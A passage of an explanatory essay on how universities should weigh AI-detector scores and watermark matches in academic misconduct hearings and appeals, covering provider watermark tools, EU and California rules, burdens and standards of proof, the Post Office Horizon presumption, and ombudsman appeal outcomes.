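Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 7, 2026. SynthID is Google's family of watermarks, and until then only journalists, researchers and other selected testers could use the site. Anyone can now sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account and upload a file (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The site recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean technology company Kakao, and support for Apple is due to follow.

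This gives limited help to a photographer or musician accused of using AI. The sample result is that the file "was made or edited with Google AI", so a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post could get the same result as someone who generated the whole scene. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the site's guidance, false detections are very rare but possible, and people should collect more than one piece of evidence. Google's researchers reported a detection rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1% for a related version of the image watermark. That false positive rate means flagging one unmarked image in 1,000, a much looser standard than 140 green words out of 400.

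Finding no signal does not clear the accused either. OpenAI says its checker for images and audio may find no signal in content its own systems made, for example because the product is unsupported or the content was edited later.

None of this covers text. In a reply on its developer forum, Google said that no public tool can check text from its hosted Gemini models. The company has open-sourced its text watermark, but the released detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

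OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, announced a watermark for text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark would reach eligible ChatGPT users in the EU over the following weeks, while business customers elsewhere could choose to turn it on. OpenAI opened the detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. It said it kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

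In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of passages of roughly 300 words. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of wording. A match on a 300-word psychology passage therefore multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 95, hardly more than the classifier did in the earlier university example. A longer passage or a stronger match could be far better evidence, but the panel would know that only if it received the probability for that essay.

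If a student is accused of pasting in 300 unedited words from a watermarked version of ChatGPT, a test with this detector that finds no watermark would divide the odds that the accusation is true by about 20. The same result would be almost no help against an accusation that the student used a different chatbot or reworded the answer.

Anthropic has also started to watermark text from Claude, its chatbot. The Next Web (2026) reports that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The EU's AI Act doesn't require marks on standard editing such as grammar correction, but Anthropic watermarks the model's output regardless. An honest student's essay could therefore carry a genuine watermark because Claude rewrote parts of it in ways the course permits. According to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, some writers already fear being marked this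 way because readers may assume that the AI did all the work.

The companies are responding to Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, so that software can identify it. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with limited exceptions, according to *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a presentation by Limante, a legal officer at the EU's AI Office. A code of practice on how to comply came out in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 50 also applies to providers that don't sign.

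The code may matter more to the accused than the Act does. Goedecke, who writes a software blog, reads the code's second commitment as a promise to let everyone in the EU check for watermarks free of charge. If that is right, a detector open only to approved researchers is at best a first step, and a student in the EU could eventually test an essay without the university's help. Even then, the student would not be guaranteed the counts or the probability behind the result.

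California's AI Transparency Act goes further on public access but does not cover text. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026.

A person accused over an essay is therefore in a weaker position than one accused over a photograph. Until text detectors are open to outside testing, a university that wants to rely on a watermark match should have an approved organisation act as neutral examiner, and give the accused the counts, the probability and a chance to ask questions. If the provider won't allow that, the university should leave the match out of the case.

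## Holding the hearing and weighing the evidence

By the time a hearing starts, the accused student may have the detector's report, its error rates and perhaps the result of a rerun. The panel still needs to know what the score may count for, who has to prove what, and how much weight to give the other evidence. An institution should settle the first two questions in its rules, because a panel that decides them during a case already knows which answers would hurt the student.

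### What the score may count for

Some universities give the score no role. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in 2023, and Curtin University in Australia announced that it would do the same from 1 January 2026, according to *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA. Australian Catholic University (ACU) turned the detector off on 17 March 2025. ACU's notice to staff, *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025), calls the change a pilot and tells lecturers to support any referral with other evidence.

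Elsewhere a flag is a reason to ask questions, and it is no longer part of the case once the lecturer has seen the drafts or talked to the student. The University of Melbourne may take this approach. According to its student union, UMSU, the university says the score is not definitive proof, but that leaves open whether a panel may count it as partial proof. The University at Buffalo has a clearer rule, which requires evidence beyond the score.

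Hardly any institution would put in writing that a detector score alone is enough evidence, but people act as if it were. *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) mentions a professor who failed his entire class after ChatGPT responded that it had written their work. The Goncourt prize treated Thélyson Orélien's novel in much the same way.

Critics argue that no procedure can make up for a detector score that nobody can check. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, points out that anyone can make a language model produce any sentence, so even a prompt that reproduced the student's essay would not prove that the student used it.

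Nobody can check a single flag against a source, but anyone with access to the detector can test it on essays of known origin. A flag can count as evidence even if innocent people sometimes trigger it, as long as they are much less likely to do so than people who used AI.

Ardito's other argument is harder to answer: a detector could be right about two texts and still lead the panel to suspect the wrong student. Suppose Alice writes her own essay, then asks a chatbot to refine it and accepts many of its suggestions. Bob generates an essay minutes before the deadline, changes some words and moves a few sentences. Alice may well get the higher score because her final text came straight out of the chatbot, although she did the work and Bob did not. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* also warns that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed.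 A score therefore can't establish a breach by itself unless the rules ban every use of AI-written text, a ban that is becoming less common.

### Detectors against teachers' hunches

Defenders of detectors reply that banning them would leave only teachers' hunches, which are worse. Experiments mostly support this claim. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) asked 89 trainee and 200 experienced teachers to tell ChatGPT's essays from pupils'. The experienced teachers recognised about 38% of the AI essays and wrongly suspected about 27% of the pupils' own. At those rates, an experienced teacher's suspicion multiplies the odds that AI wrote an essay by only about 1.4. Both groups were also too confident in their answers.

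Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted 33 exam answers written by GPT-4 in five psychology modules at the University of Reading, and markers who weren't looking for AI text missed 94% of them. A panel can learn little from this about false accusations, but it undermines any claim that experienced markers can recognise AI text just by reading it.

Some readers are much better than others at recognising AI writing. In a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), the majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong on only one of 300 articles, while people who rarely used chatbots for writing wrongly labelled about half of the human articles as AI. A panel that relies on a lecturer's ability to spot AI writing should ask whether anyone has tested it, which takes an afternoon and 20 essays of known origin.

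ACU's experience fits the defenders' argument. Its notice referred staff to guides on features of AI writing to look for, and students have continued to complain about accusations since the university stopped using the detector. One wrote in September 2025 that the university apparently thought AI had made up a patient's heart rate.

But the comparison between detector and hunch leaves out how seeing the score first can affect a person's judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers got about 80% of the cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

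People don't always defer to a score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where a fault had made some risk scores wrong. The call screeners followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, possibly because they could check them against the caller's account and the family's records. An essay panel with only the essay and the score is closer to the radiologists' position, but without comparable training.

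Panel members can read the essay, the drafts and the student's statement first, and each can write down a provisional view before opening the detector report. They will know that something prompted the case, but they won't have a score such as "84%" in mind while they read.

The Buffalo rule looks best for an institution that knows its detector's error rates, as long as the panel doesn't count a hunch formed after the flag as additional evidence. An institution that doesn't know the error rates should use the flag only to start a conversation. Strict rules can discourage instructors from reporting cheating. Research that Gorichanaz reviews suggests that more than 40% of instructors have ignored cheating they had detected, partly because convincing evidence is hard to gather and the process takes so long.

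### Australian Catholic University: students asked to clear themselves

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's public broadcaster ABC, describes a case in which the burden of proof shifted to students. Academic integrity officers at ACU emailed students asking for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. The university says it no longer does this.

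A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student sent in dozens of pages of evidence after Turnitin scored their essay 84% AI. When the student asked the university for more of its evidence, it sent back a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

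Internal documents seen by the ABC recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU calls those figures "substantially overstated" and has not published a total, but it confirms that it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the breaches it upheld involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI. The summary at the top of the ABC article says the university used AI to accuse about 6,000 students, which the documents don't support because their total includes cases unrelated to AI. No one outside ACU knows how many students were innocent, either among those whose referrals were dismissed or among the rest.

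ACU also says that it immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin score was the only evidence. That is hard to reconcile with emails and documents obtained by the ABC, which indicate that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. Even if the university's account is correct, the rule protected students only after they had been accused and had started looking for their notes.

### Who has to prove what

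Proving that you wrote something is hard because ordinary writing leaves few dated records. Some people draft in one sitting or on paper, or save each draft over the last one.

Suppose 60% of honest students can produce convincing drafts, and 10% of cheats can fake them. Producing drafts then divides the odds of AI authorship by six. Failing to produce them multiplies the odds by only 2.25, because 90% of cheats can't produce drafts but 40% of honest students can't either. A panel that treats missing drafts as proof would punish 40% of the innocent people it hears. These percentages are invented, but missing drafts will be weaker evidence than convincing drafts wherever many honest writers don't keep records.

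The institution should have to prove the case. Administrative law separates two duties that universities tend to confuse. The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the panel in the end, and in Minnesota's administrative hearings it falls on the party that wants something done (Greller, Swanson and Kalar, 2022, *Evidence*). The "burden of going forward" is the duty to produce some evidence next, and it can pass back and forth. A well-supported flag may fairly oblige a student to respond, but it doesn't oblige the student to disprove it.

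How sure the panel must be depends on what a mistake costs. If punishing an innocent student is k times as bad as clearing a guilty one, and P is the probability that the student broke the rule, then punishing does less expected harm than clearing only when

P > k ÷ (k + 1)

If punishing an innocent student and clearing a guilty one are equally bad, the panel needs to be more than 50% sure of guilt, which is the "preponderance" standard in most American codes. If wrongful punishment is four times as bad, the panel needs to be 80% sure, and if it is ten times as bad, 91% sure. The 50% standard might be justified when the penalty is a compulsory workshop, but hardly anyone would say that wrongly expelling a student is no worse than letting a cheat get away with one essay.

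Many codes have a single standard of proof for every penalty. The Minnesota Supreme Court kept the preponderance standard in *In re Wang*, a dentist's disciplinary case, but said that in cases with such serious consequences a decision-maker should be persuaded "only by evidence with heft", and it reversed the finding against him. A university could adopt the same approach for suspensions and expulsions without rewriting its code.

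### The computer that was presumed to be right

Britain has already tried making the accused prove that a machine was wrong. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office, which prosecuted its own cases, was among those who wanted the rule repealed, according to the Law Gazette. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the result as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it isn't.

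Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of theft, fraud and false accounting. In theory, they could have rebutted the presumption that the computer was working correctly, but the evidence they needed was in a system other people controlled. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that an Act of Parliament quashed convictions from the Horizon years in May 2024.

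The presumption was only one cause. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose the evidence, which kept the accused from challenging Horizon effectively. A university that takes on the burden of proof but withholds the detector report would fix only part of the problem.

Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence between January and April 2025, and listed "automated fraud or plagiarism detection software" among the systems a new rule should cover. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish the presumption and admit challenged computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the government signalled that it would address the matter through court rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France,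 Germany and India all require more proof of reliability than Britain does, and that their criminal courts still function. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron asking how anyone could assert their case "without having proper access to the system". The new rules would still have to address that question.

None of this binds a campus panel, but a lecturer who says "the software flagged you, so explain it" is applying the same presumption. The presumption is worse on campus in one respect, because Horizon malfunctioned, whereas a detector that wrongly flags one essay in 200 may be working as intended. A certificate that the software was running properly, of the kind section 69 required, would therefore not help the accused much. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* makes a related point, that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated now that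 investigators use models whose outputs are probabilities. Proof that a detector is reliable has to consist of its error rates on writing like the accused's.

### Second-hand evidence and proposed Rule 707

A lecturer who reports a Turnitin result to a panel is in much the same position as a witness who repeats what someone else said. Courts call this hearsay and usually exclude it, because nobody can question the original speaker. Administrative hearings admit hearsay, but under the residuum rule they may not base a finding on it alone. At least some of the support must be evidence that a court would accept.

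The rule's status is uncertain even in Minnesota, where courts have followed it without naming it. Commentators have criticised it, and Greller and colleagues question how long it will last, but they still advise against relying on uncorroborated hearsay for important facts. The state's Court of Appeals once reversed a school expulsion that rested on two police officers' accounts of what absent witnesses had told them. The witnesses' allegations contradicted each other. Advisers have reason to object to hearsay during the hearing and have the objection recorded, because a party who stays silent may lose the point on appeal.

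It is doubtful that a detector's output is hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule exists to secure cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin disagrees with the committee's approach and looks to hearsay law for the solution. He notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

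Federal courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, but a witness who merely "pressed the button" and printed the result can avoid that requirement. The committee's draft Rule 707, published in August 2025, would apply the expert standards to the output itself. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to go ahead for now and rewrote the text for further study. Under the redraft, a party offering AI evidence would have to give notice and show that the output will help the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily also need an expert to explain the system.

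Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. The rule would never have applied to university hearings, but its tests are still worth borrowing. A lecturer with a Turnitin login is the kind of person the committee had in mind, someone who can run the software but not necessarily explain its results. At a minimum, someone at the hearing should be able to say what the score measures and how often it is wrong. If nobody can, the panel should give the score no weight.

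### Weighing everything else

Every other kind of evidence can mislead too, sometimes in both directions.

| Evidence | How it can hurt an honest writer | How it can help a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Draft history | They wrote offline, pasted from their own notes or overwrote the file | They typed out a chatbot's text bit by bit |
| Notes | They don't take any, or threw them away | They made them after the accusation |
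| Oral examination | Nerves, a second language, a disability or a long delay | They studied the essay the night before |
| Earlier work | They improved, had a tutor or wrote in a different genre | The earlier work was also AI-written |
| Invented references | They copied a bad citation or let software scramble the list | They checked every reference |
| Chatbot comparison | A narrow question produces similar answers | They used another chatbot or a better prompt |
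| Rival detectors | The detectors share the same mistakes | They submitted only the clean results |

Draft histories have the best record of clearing people. Ardito cites one student who proved her innocence in 2023 with the versions Google Docs had saved automatically, and another who needed a lawyer and a linguistics expert to get the case dropped. A panel should look for what is tedious to fake, such as abandoned paragraphs, a source the writer used and then dropped, or a change of argument halfway through. It should ask about a large block of pasted text before drawing a conclusion, because many people write in one program and submit from another.

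Notes support a student's account best when something shows when they were written, like an email to a tutor or a library loan. Panels shouldn't demand search histories, which ACU did, because they can be as private as chat histories. If a student volunteers one, the panel can ask for only the relevant days.

An oral examination tests whether the student understands the essay, not who wrote it. Alice would pass, and Bob might too if he read his essay carefully. How much a poor performance proves depends on the conditions. Suppose 80% of students who submitted AI-written essays would fail the questions. If 20% of honest students would also fail, a failure multiplies the odds of AI authorship by four. If the examiner waits two months and then questions a frightened student without warning, perhaps 50% of honest students would fail, and a failure would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

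Good conditions are not difficult to arrange. The examiner should hold the conversation within days, let the student refer to the essay, and ask about choices, such as why the student used a particular source, what the first plan looked like, and which paragraph gave the most trouble. The examiner should also ask similar questions about a piece of the student's work that nobody disputes, as a baseline. If the student is just as vague about that piece, vagueness about the disputed essay proves little.

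Lecturers most naturally turn to a jump in quality from earlier work as evidence of AI use, but good teaching is also supposed to produce such a jump. The comparison is fairer if the panel has several earlier pieces of the same kind. A timed exam is a poor baseline for coursework, since almost everyone writes worse under time pressure. The panel should also ask whether a tutor or writing centre helped, as one had in Orion Newby's case.

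A comparison between the disputed essay and a chatbot's answers needs a control, which accusers rarely include. The tester should put the essay question to the chatbot several times, then measure how closely its answers resemble both the disputed essay and essays that students wrote on the same question before November 2022. If the older essays resemble the chatbot's answers just as closely, the resemblance comes from the question.

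A student who submits results from other detectors should report every scan, and so should an accuser, because anyone can scan an essay repeatedly and submit only the results that support their case.

### Invented references and the Dubai thesis

Invented references come closest to physical evidence, because anyone can look for the source and fail to find it. On 29 October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation rejected a master's student's appeal against dismissal over a thesis on international dispute resolution law. *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Birmingham Law School investigator concluded that the student had generated parts of the thesis with AI and copied others without acknowledgement.

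The student argued that AI-detection software was unreliable, but the court held that this did not invalidate the rest of the evidence. A court-appointed expert had found inaccurate references and judicial rulings that did not exist, and the court considered this enough to support a finding of misconduct. The student also objected that the expert had exceeded the assignment by checking the references, but the judges thought the checks were relevant to the integrity of the work.

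This is a good model of how to handle a doubtful score. The finding survived because it did not depend on the detector. The fake rulings proved that the student had cited cases that did not exist, which is serious in a law thesis whoever or whatever made them up, but they did not prove AI authorship. Institutions would often do better to charge what they can prove. A student accused of citing a case that does not exist can answer by producing the ruling, and the panel does not have to decide who wrote the sentences around it.

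A false reference is weak evidence that AI wrote the prose if the student used AI only to format the bibliography, as the Groningen student said and the Dutch judge largely confirmed. Wrong page numbers and misspelt author names are ordinary human errors. A plausible title credited to a real author and a real journal that never published it is far more typical of a chatbot, though students sometimes copy such references from one another or from websites. The panel should search for each reference before the hearing and ask the student where they found it.

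### Fairness in the room

Gorichanaz collected 49 Reddit posts, with the discussions below them, by students accused of using ChatGPT, most of whom said the accusation was false. One of the five themes in the discussions was a legalistic stance, with students preparing as if for a trial by trading argument strategies and advice on gathering evidence with strangers online. Other themes were whether teachers trusted students or technology, and what counted as cheating. Nobody could verify the stories, and people with a grievance are more likely to post, so the study is better evidence of how accused students prepare than of how often universities get these cases wrong.

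An accused student should have an adviser at the hearing. Codes that forbid advisers to speak lose most of the benefit, because a frightened student can easily miss that the panel has misread the report, and a silent adviser cannot point it out. The adviser should at least be able to ask for a break and put questions through the chair.

The accused also need time to prepare. Students at ACU said they heard of the accusation at the end of the semester and had little time to reply, though the university then took months. The Maastricht law student had only a weekend to review the faculty's written case. Two weeks with the full file seems a reasonable minimum, with more time if the student needs to run tests or find an expert.

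Language and disability affect how a student comes across as well as what they can say. Many people write better in a second language than they speak it, so a gap between the essay and the interview is weak evidence unless the panel knows how large that gap usually is for this student. An interpreter or written questions would help. An autistic student may answer literally, avoid eye contact or need longer to reply, and a panel could mistake any of these for evasion. Sending the main questions in advance carries little risk, because preparation helps an honest student more than a cheat, who still has to invent an account that fits the documents.

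Accused students may also feel pressure to confess. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports on a survey of students at two Australian universities, and many codes offer an anxious student a lighter penalty for admitting the charge early. Dervan and Edkins (2013), in *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma*, tested the effect of such offers by accusing both students who had cheated on a task and students who had not. The students could admit to cheating and lose their payment for taking part, or go before an academic review board and risk a worse penalty. About 89% of the guilty students and about 56% of the innocent ones took the deal.

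On those figures, an admission made in return for leniency multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.6. A panel can learn more by asking which chatbot the student used, for which paragraphs and with what instructions, since an innocent person will struggle to give details that match the text. It should also check exactly what the student admitted. Newby reportedly admitted only to using Grammarly, which many courses allow. Institutions should disclose the full file before they offer any deal, and should never raise the penalty because the student asked for a hearing.

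### Signs that the hearing only ratified the score

A hearing can have an adviser, a chair and minutes and still only confirm the detector's score. One student at the University of Melbourne told UMSU that the panel asked a single question, about why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student also heard there that the panel knew "how unreliable the detection technology is". The university dropped the allegation the following week, which was the right result, but it could have done so without a hearing.

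Someone reviewing a file can look for these signs:

- The questions are about the score ("why did it say 84%?"), and none are about the essay's sources, argument or drafting.
- All the corroboration is about style, and the accuser first recorded it after the scan.
- The panel can't say what the student could have produced that would have changed its mind.
- The reasons treat missing drafts, a refusal to hand over a search history or visible nerves as proof.
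- Nobody looked up the references or opened the version history, although the student supplied both.
- The finding would collapse if someone crossed out the percentage. A reviewer can test this in a few minutes by reading the decision letter without it.

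## Designing the appeal and putting errors right

If a hearing only confirmed the detector's score, an appeal is the accused student's last chance inside the university. Most appeals are made on other grounds. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews unresolved student complaints in England and Wales. In more than two-thirds of the academic appeals that reached it in 2025, students said that illness or another personal problem had affected their work. A student who says "I wrote this" needs a reviewer who can re-examine the facts, and appeal rules often don't provide one.

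### Rules, standards and the right to a result

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give people a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They sort existing systems along two axes to show what such a right could look like.

One axis runs from rules to standards. Rules fix in advance what each side must do and by when, while standards require something general, such as a fair review, and leave the details to whoever applies them. The other runs from procedure to substance. Some systems promise only a process, while others also entitle people to a particular result if the facts support their case. The combinations give four types, and Kaminski and Urban discuss a real example of each.

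| | Process only | Process and a right to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | US copyright takedowns. If a user objects to a removal, the platform must restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues | US credit card errors. The card company must investigate within 90 days and correct a wrong charge |
| Standards | Article 22 of the GDPR. The controller must let people contest an automated decision, but the text doesn't say how | The EU "right to be forgotten". A search engine must remove links when a person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in them |

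A typical university appeal combines rules, such as the time limit and the form, with standards, such as "material irregularity" as a ground for appeal. It deals almost entirely with process, so a student who proves a procedural fault usually gets a new hearing, while one who can prove only that the panel was wrong may get nothing. An Article 22 challenge is also a process governed by a standard, although a student in the EU can sometimes argue that the university had no right to automate the decision.

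Rules suit people without lawyers, because anyone can see whether the university missed a date, but they also encourage box-ticking. Standards can fit an unusual case, but the university usually decides what they mean. For AI accusations, a sensible combination is fixed rules for disclosure, deadlines and written reasons; a standard for weighing the evidence; and a right to have the university annul the finding if the evidence no longer supports it.

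### Who hears the appeal

The reviewer should have had no part in the accusation or the finding, and must be able to reverse the finding. Adelphi failed the first requirement when the officer who had decided against Orion Newby also rejected his appeal. A single senior official is quick and cheap but may be reluctant to overrule colleagues. A panel costs more. An outside body is the most independent but the slowest.

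Reviewers also need to understand the software. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report based on a workshop about automated government decisions, recommends special training for the officials who hear appeals. Its 17 recommendations are expert advice for governments, and nobody has tested them as a package. The training recommendation applies easily to a campus, because a reviewer who thinks that "84% AI" means an 84% chance of guilt will reject nearly every appeal.

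In *What's the Appeal?*, a study of what people find fair, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer. They also associated fairness with a better chance of winning, so their views of fairness partly reflect self-interest.

Adding an appeal does not guarantee that people will think a system is fair. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several appeal designs for social media moderation, and none made the decisions seem fairer than having no appeal. But in an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), people rated a procedure as fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke after the decision was final. A university could therefore get good feedback on an appeal that never changes anything, so it should track how many decisions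 are reversed as well as how satisfied students are.

### On what grounds

Many codes allow appeals on three grounds: a procedural fault, new evidence, or a disproportionate penalty. The limit is meant to ensure that not everyone who loses gets a second hearing. But if a panel followed every step in the code and still misread a detector score, none of these grounds fits.

The OIA published six case summaries about AI on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. One of them, in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), concerns an international student who had to attend a viva (oral examination) after a Turnitin flag. The university gave a zero because the student had not shown a good understanding of the work. The student appealed, saying that a long time had passed since submission and that they had believed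 Grammarly was allowed. The university replied that "the grounds had not been met".

The OIA upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva, had not asked how the student wrote the work, and had not seriously considered the point about Grammarly.

Landau and colleagues recommend that people be able to raise any factor relevant to the legal test, even if the automated process ignored it. A detector analyzes only the text, but the university's rule may depend on permitted help, missing instructions or who did the work. An appeal limited to whether staff used the detector properly would exclude those factors.

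The simplest fix is to add a fourth ground for appeal, that the evidence does not support the finding. This would bring more appeals, so a university could reserve full rehearings for suspensions, expulsions and anything that delays graduation, and review other cases on paper, with a meeting on request.

### New evidence and a new test

Codes often admit new evidence on appeal only if the student could not reasonably have produced it earlier. That is fair for a notebook the student forgot to bring, but unfair for anything the university held back or for a test the student requested and the panel refused. The appeal should accept both, and it is also a suitable stage for a rerun or a set of queries if there was no time for one before the hearing.

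A retest requires the detector version that produced the flag, which is why Landau and colleagues call reproducibility crucial. If the vendor has retired that version and nobody can rerun it, the reviewer should disregard the flag. Getting the same score again is only weak evidence that the flag was correct, because a rerun repeats the detector's errors.

Reviewers should read the original records as well as the panel's summary of them. In another OIA case, a university said that a student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. In the transcript, the student described using Google to find synonyms. The university had also failed to show what evidence led to the AI finding, and the OIA thought this could have made it harder for the student to appeal. The OIA let a separate finding of collusion stand but told the university to reconsider the allegations, with a new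 statement from the student.

If the university brings new evidence during an appeal, the case should go back to a first-stage panel, because otherwise the student could not appeal the reviewer's findings on that evidence. An appeal should never lead to a heavier penalty, or innocent students will be afraid to use it.

### Deadlines, and whether the penalty waits

Both the student and the university should have deadlines. The student might have ten working days to appeal after receiving the full file and the written reasons, and the university might have twenty to reply. US credit card rules similarly give customers 60 days to dispute a charge and set deadlines for the company to acknowledge and resolve the dispute. A quick decision doesn't show that an appeal was handled fairly, since Adelphi rejected Newby's in two days.

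After a long delay, even a successful appeal may not put things right. The OIA's annual report describes a case, unrelated to AI, in which a student complained a year after the university's final decision. The OIA rejected the complaint and noted that even if it had agreed with the student, nothing it recommended could have let them graduate with their classmates.

Even prompt students wait about seven months, long enough to lose a job offer or a place on a master's course. That total allows six weeks for the internal appeal. In late 2025 they were reaching the OIA about three months after their university's final letter, and the OIA took 81 days on average to deal with a case.

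The penalty should therefore normally wait for the internal appeal. The credit card rules again provide a model, because the company can't collect a disputed charge or report it as overdue while it investigates. A student accused of using a chatbot endangers nobody, so the usual safety argument for immediate punishment doesn't apply. A firm deadline for the university's decision limits what students can gain by appealing only to delay the penalty. Students can't rely on judges to delay it, since courts refused to do so in Harris, Rignol and Doe.

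Withholding a result can harm a student. The Australian nursing student whose transcript read "results withheld" believed she lost a job because of it. The university could report an accused student's other marks as usual and provide a letter saying that one result is pending, without giving the reason. It should also delay telling immigration authorities that a foreign student has been expelled, as far as the law allows.

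### What reasons the reviewer must give

The OIA's *Casework note* on AI asks universities to give clear reasons for a finding and to explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. An appeal decision should meet the same standard and answer each main point the student raised.

Universities failed on this in two of the published cases. In the first, according to the OIA's summary, an autistic student received a zero for an essay after a panel considered their written evidence and compared the essay with their other work. On appeal, the student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay that the university accepted they had written. The university rejected the appeal. The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied on the detector alone, but found that it had not properly considered the student's planning notes, had withheld some of the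 comparison essays, and had not given sufficient reasons. When the university reconsidered, it found no misconduct.

The other case involved invented references, which are usually strong evidence of AI use. A postgraduate said they had recorded the references wrongly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university upheld the allegation without explaining why this did not persuade it. The OIA invited the university to settle, and it agreed to reconsider the case. The student may still have used AI, but the decision did not show whether the university had checked.

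A university can defend its decision if it has weighed the evidence and can show that it told the student the rules. One student had not declared using AI for a dissertation, although the form asked, but admitted it in a viva. The university considered the admission, the draft notes and the student's replies. It could also show that it had drawn the student's attention to the rules, including in an earlier misconduct case. The student was disappointed to get no credit for honesty, but the OIA rejected the complaint.

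### How often reviews find something wrong

No national figures show how often appeals against AI accusations succeed. The OIA's general complaint figures are the closest available. Students got a favourable outcome in 20% of the 3,950 complaints it closed in 2025. It upheld 2% in full and 5% in part, and 13% were settled. In another 7%, it judged that the university had already made a reasonable offer.

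About 29% of the complaints were ineligible or withdrawn. Of the rest, roughly 29% ended well for the student, or 39% including the reasonable offers. All of these students had already been through their university's own procedure, or should have been, so these rates measure how often a second review helps after the first has failed.

The OIA rejected 61% of complaints about academic discipline, which made up only 5% of the complaints it received. It does not report AI cases separately, but says their number has not grown rapidly.

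Australia's National Student Ombudsman opened in February 2025. It can examine a university's appeal process but not academic judgement, and it can require the university to investigate a complaint and report back. Its *NSO Annual Report 2024-25* records 1,470 complaints in the first five months, with unmet academic requirements and misconduct as the third most common subject. The three case studies on its website, all from February 2026, concern exam adjustments, a change of provider and unmet academic requirements, so it has no public example on AI accusations to compare with the OIA's.

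Neither body reviews academic judgement, so a university could protect a weak finding from review by presenting a lecturer's suspicion as expert marking. But who wrote the work is a question of fact, so an ombudsman can reasonably ask what evidence supports the finding.

Some students win appeals without outside help. In October 2026, Wallace reported one such case, in which a final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F. The case shows that an internal appeal can work, but not how often, because students who lose or never appeal seldom make the news. The reversal should also prompt the university to ask whether the same instructor or tool had led to other F grades.

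### Why a low appeal rate doesn't show accuracy

A university may say that its detector must be reliable because hardly anyone appeals. The number of reversals is the product of three things:

reversals = wrongful findings × share of wrongly punished students who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

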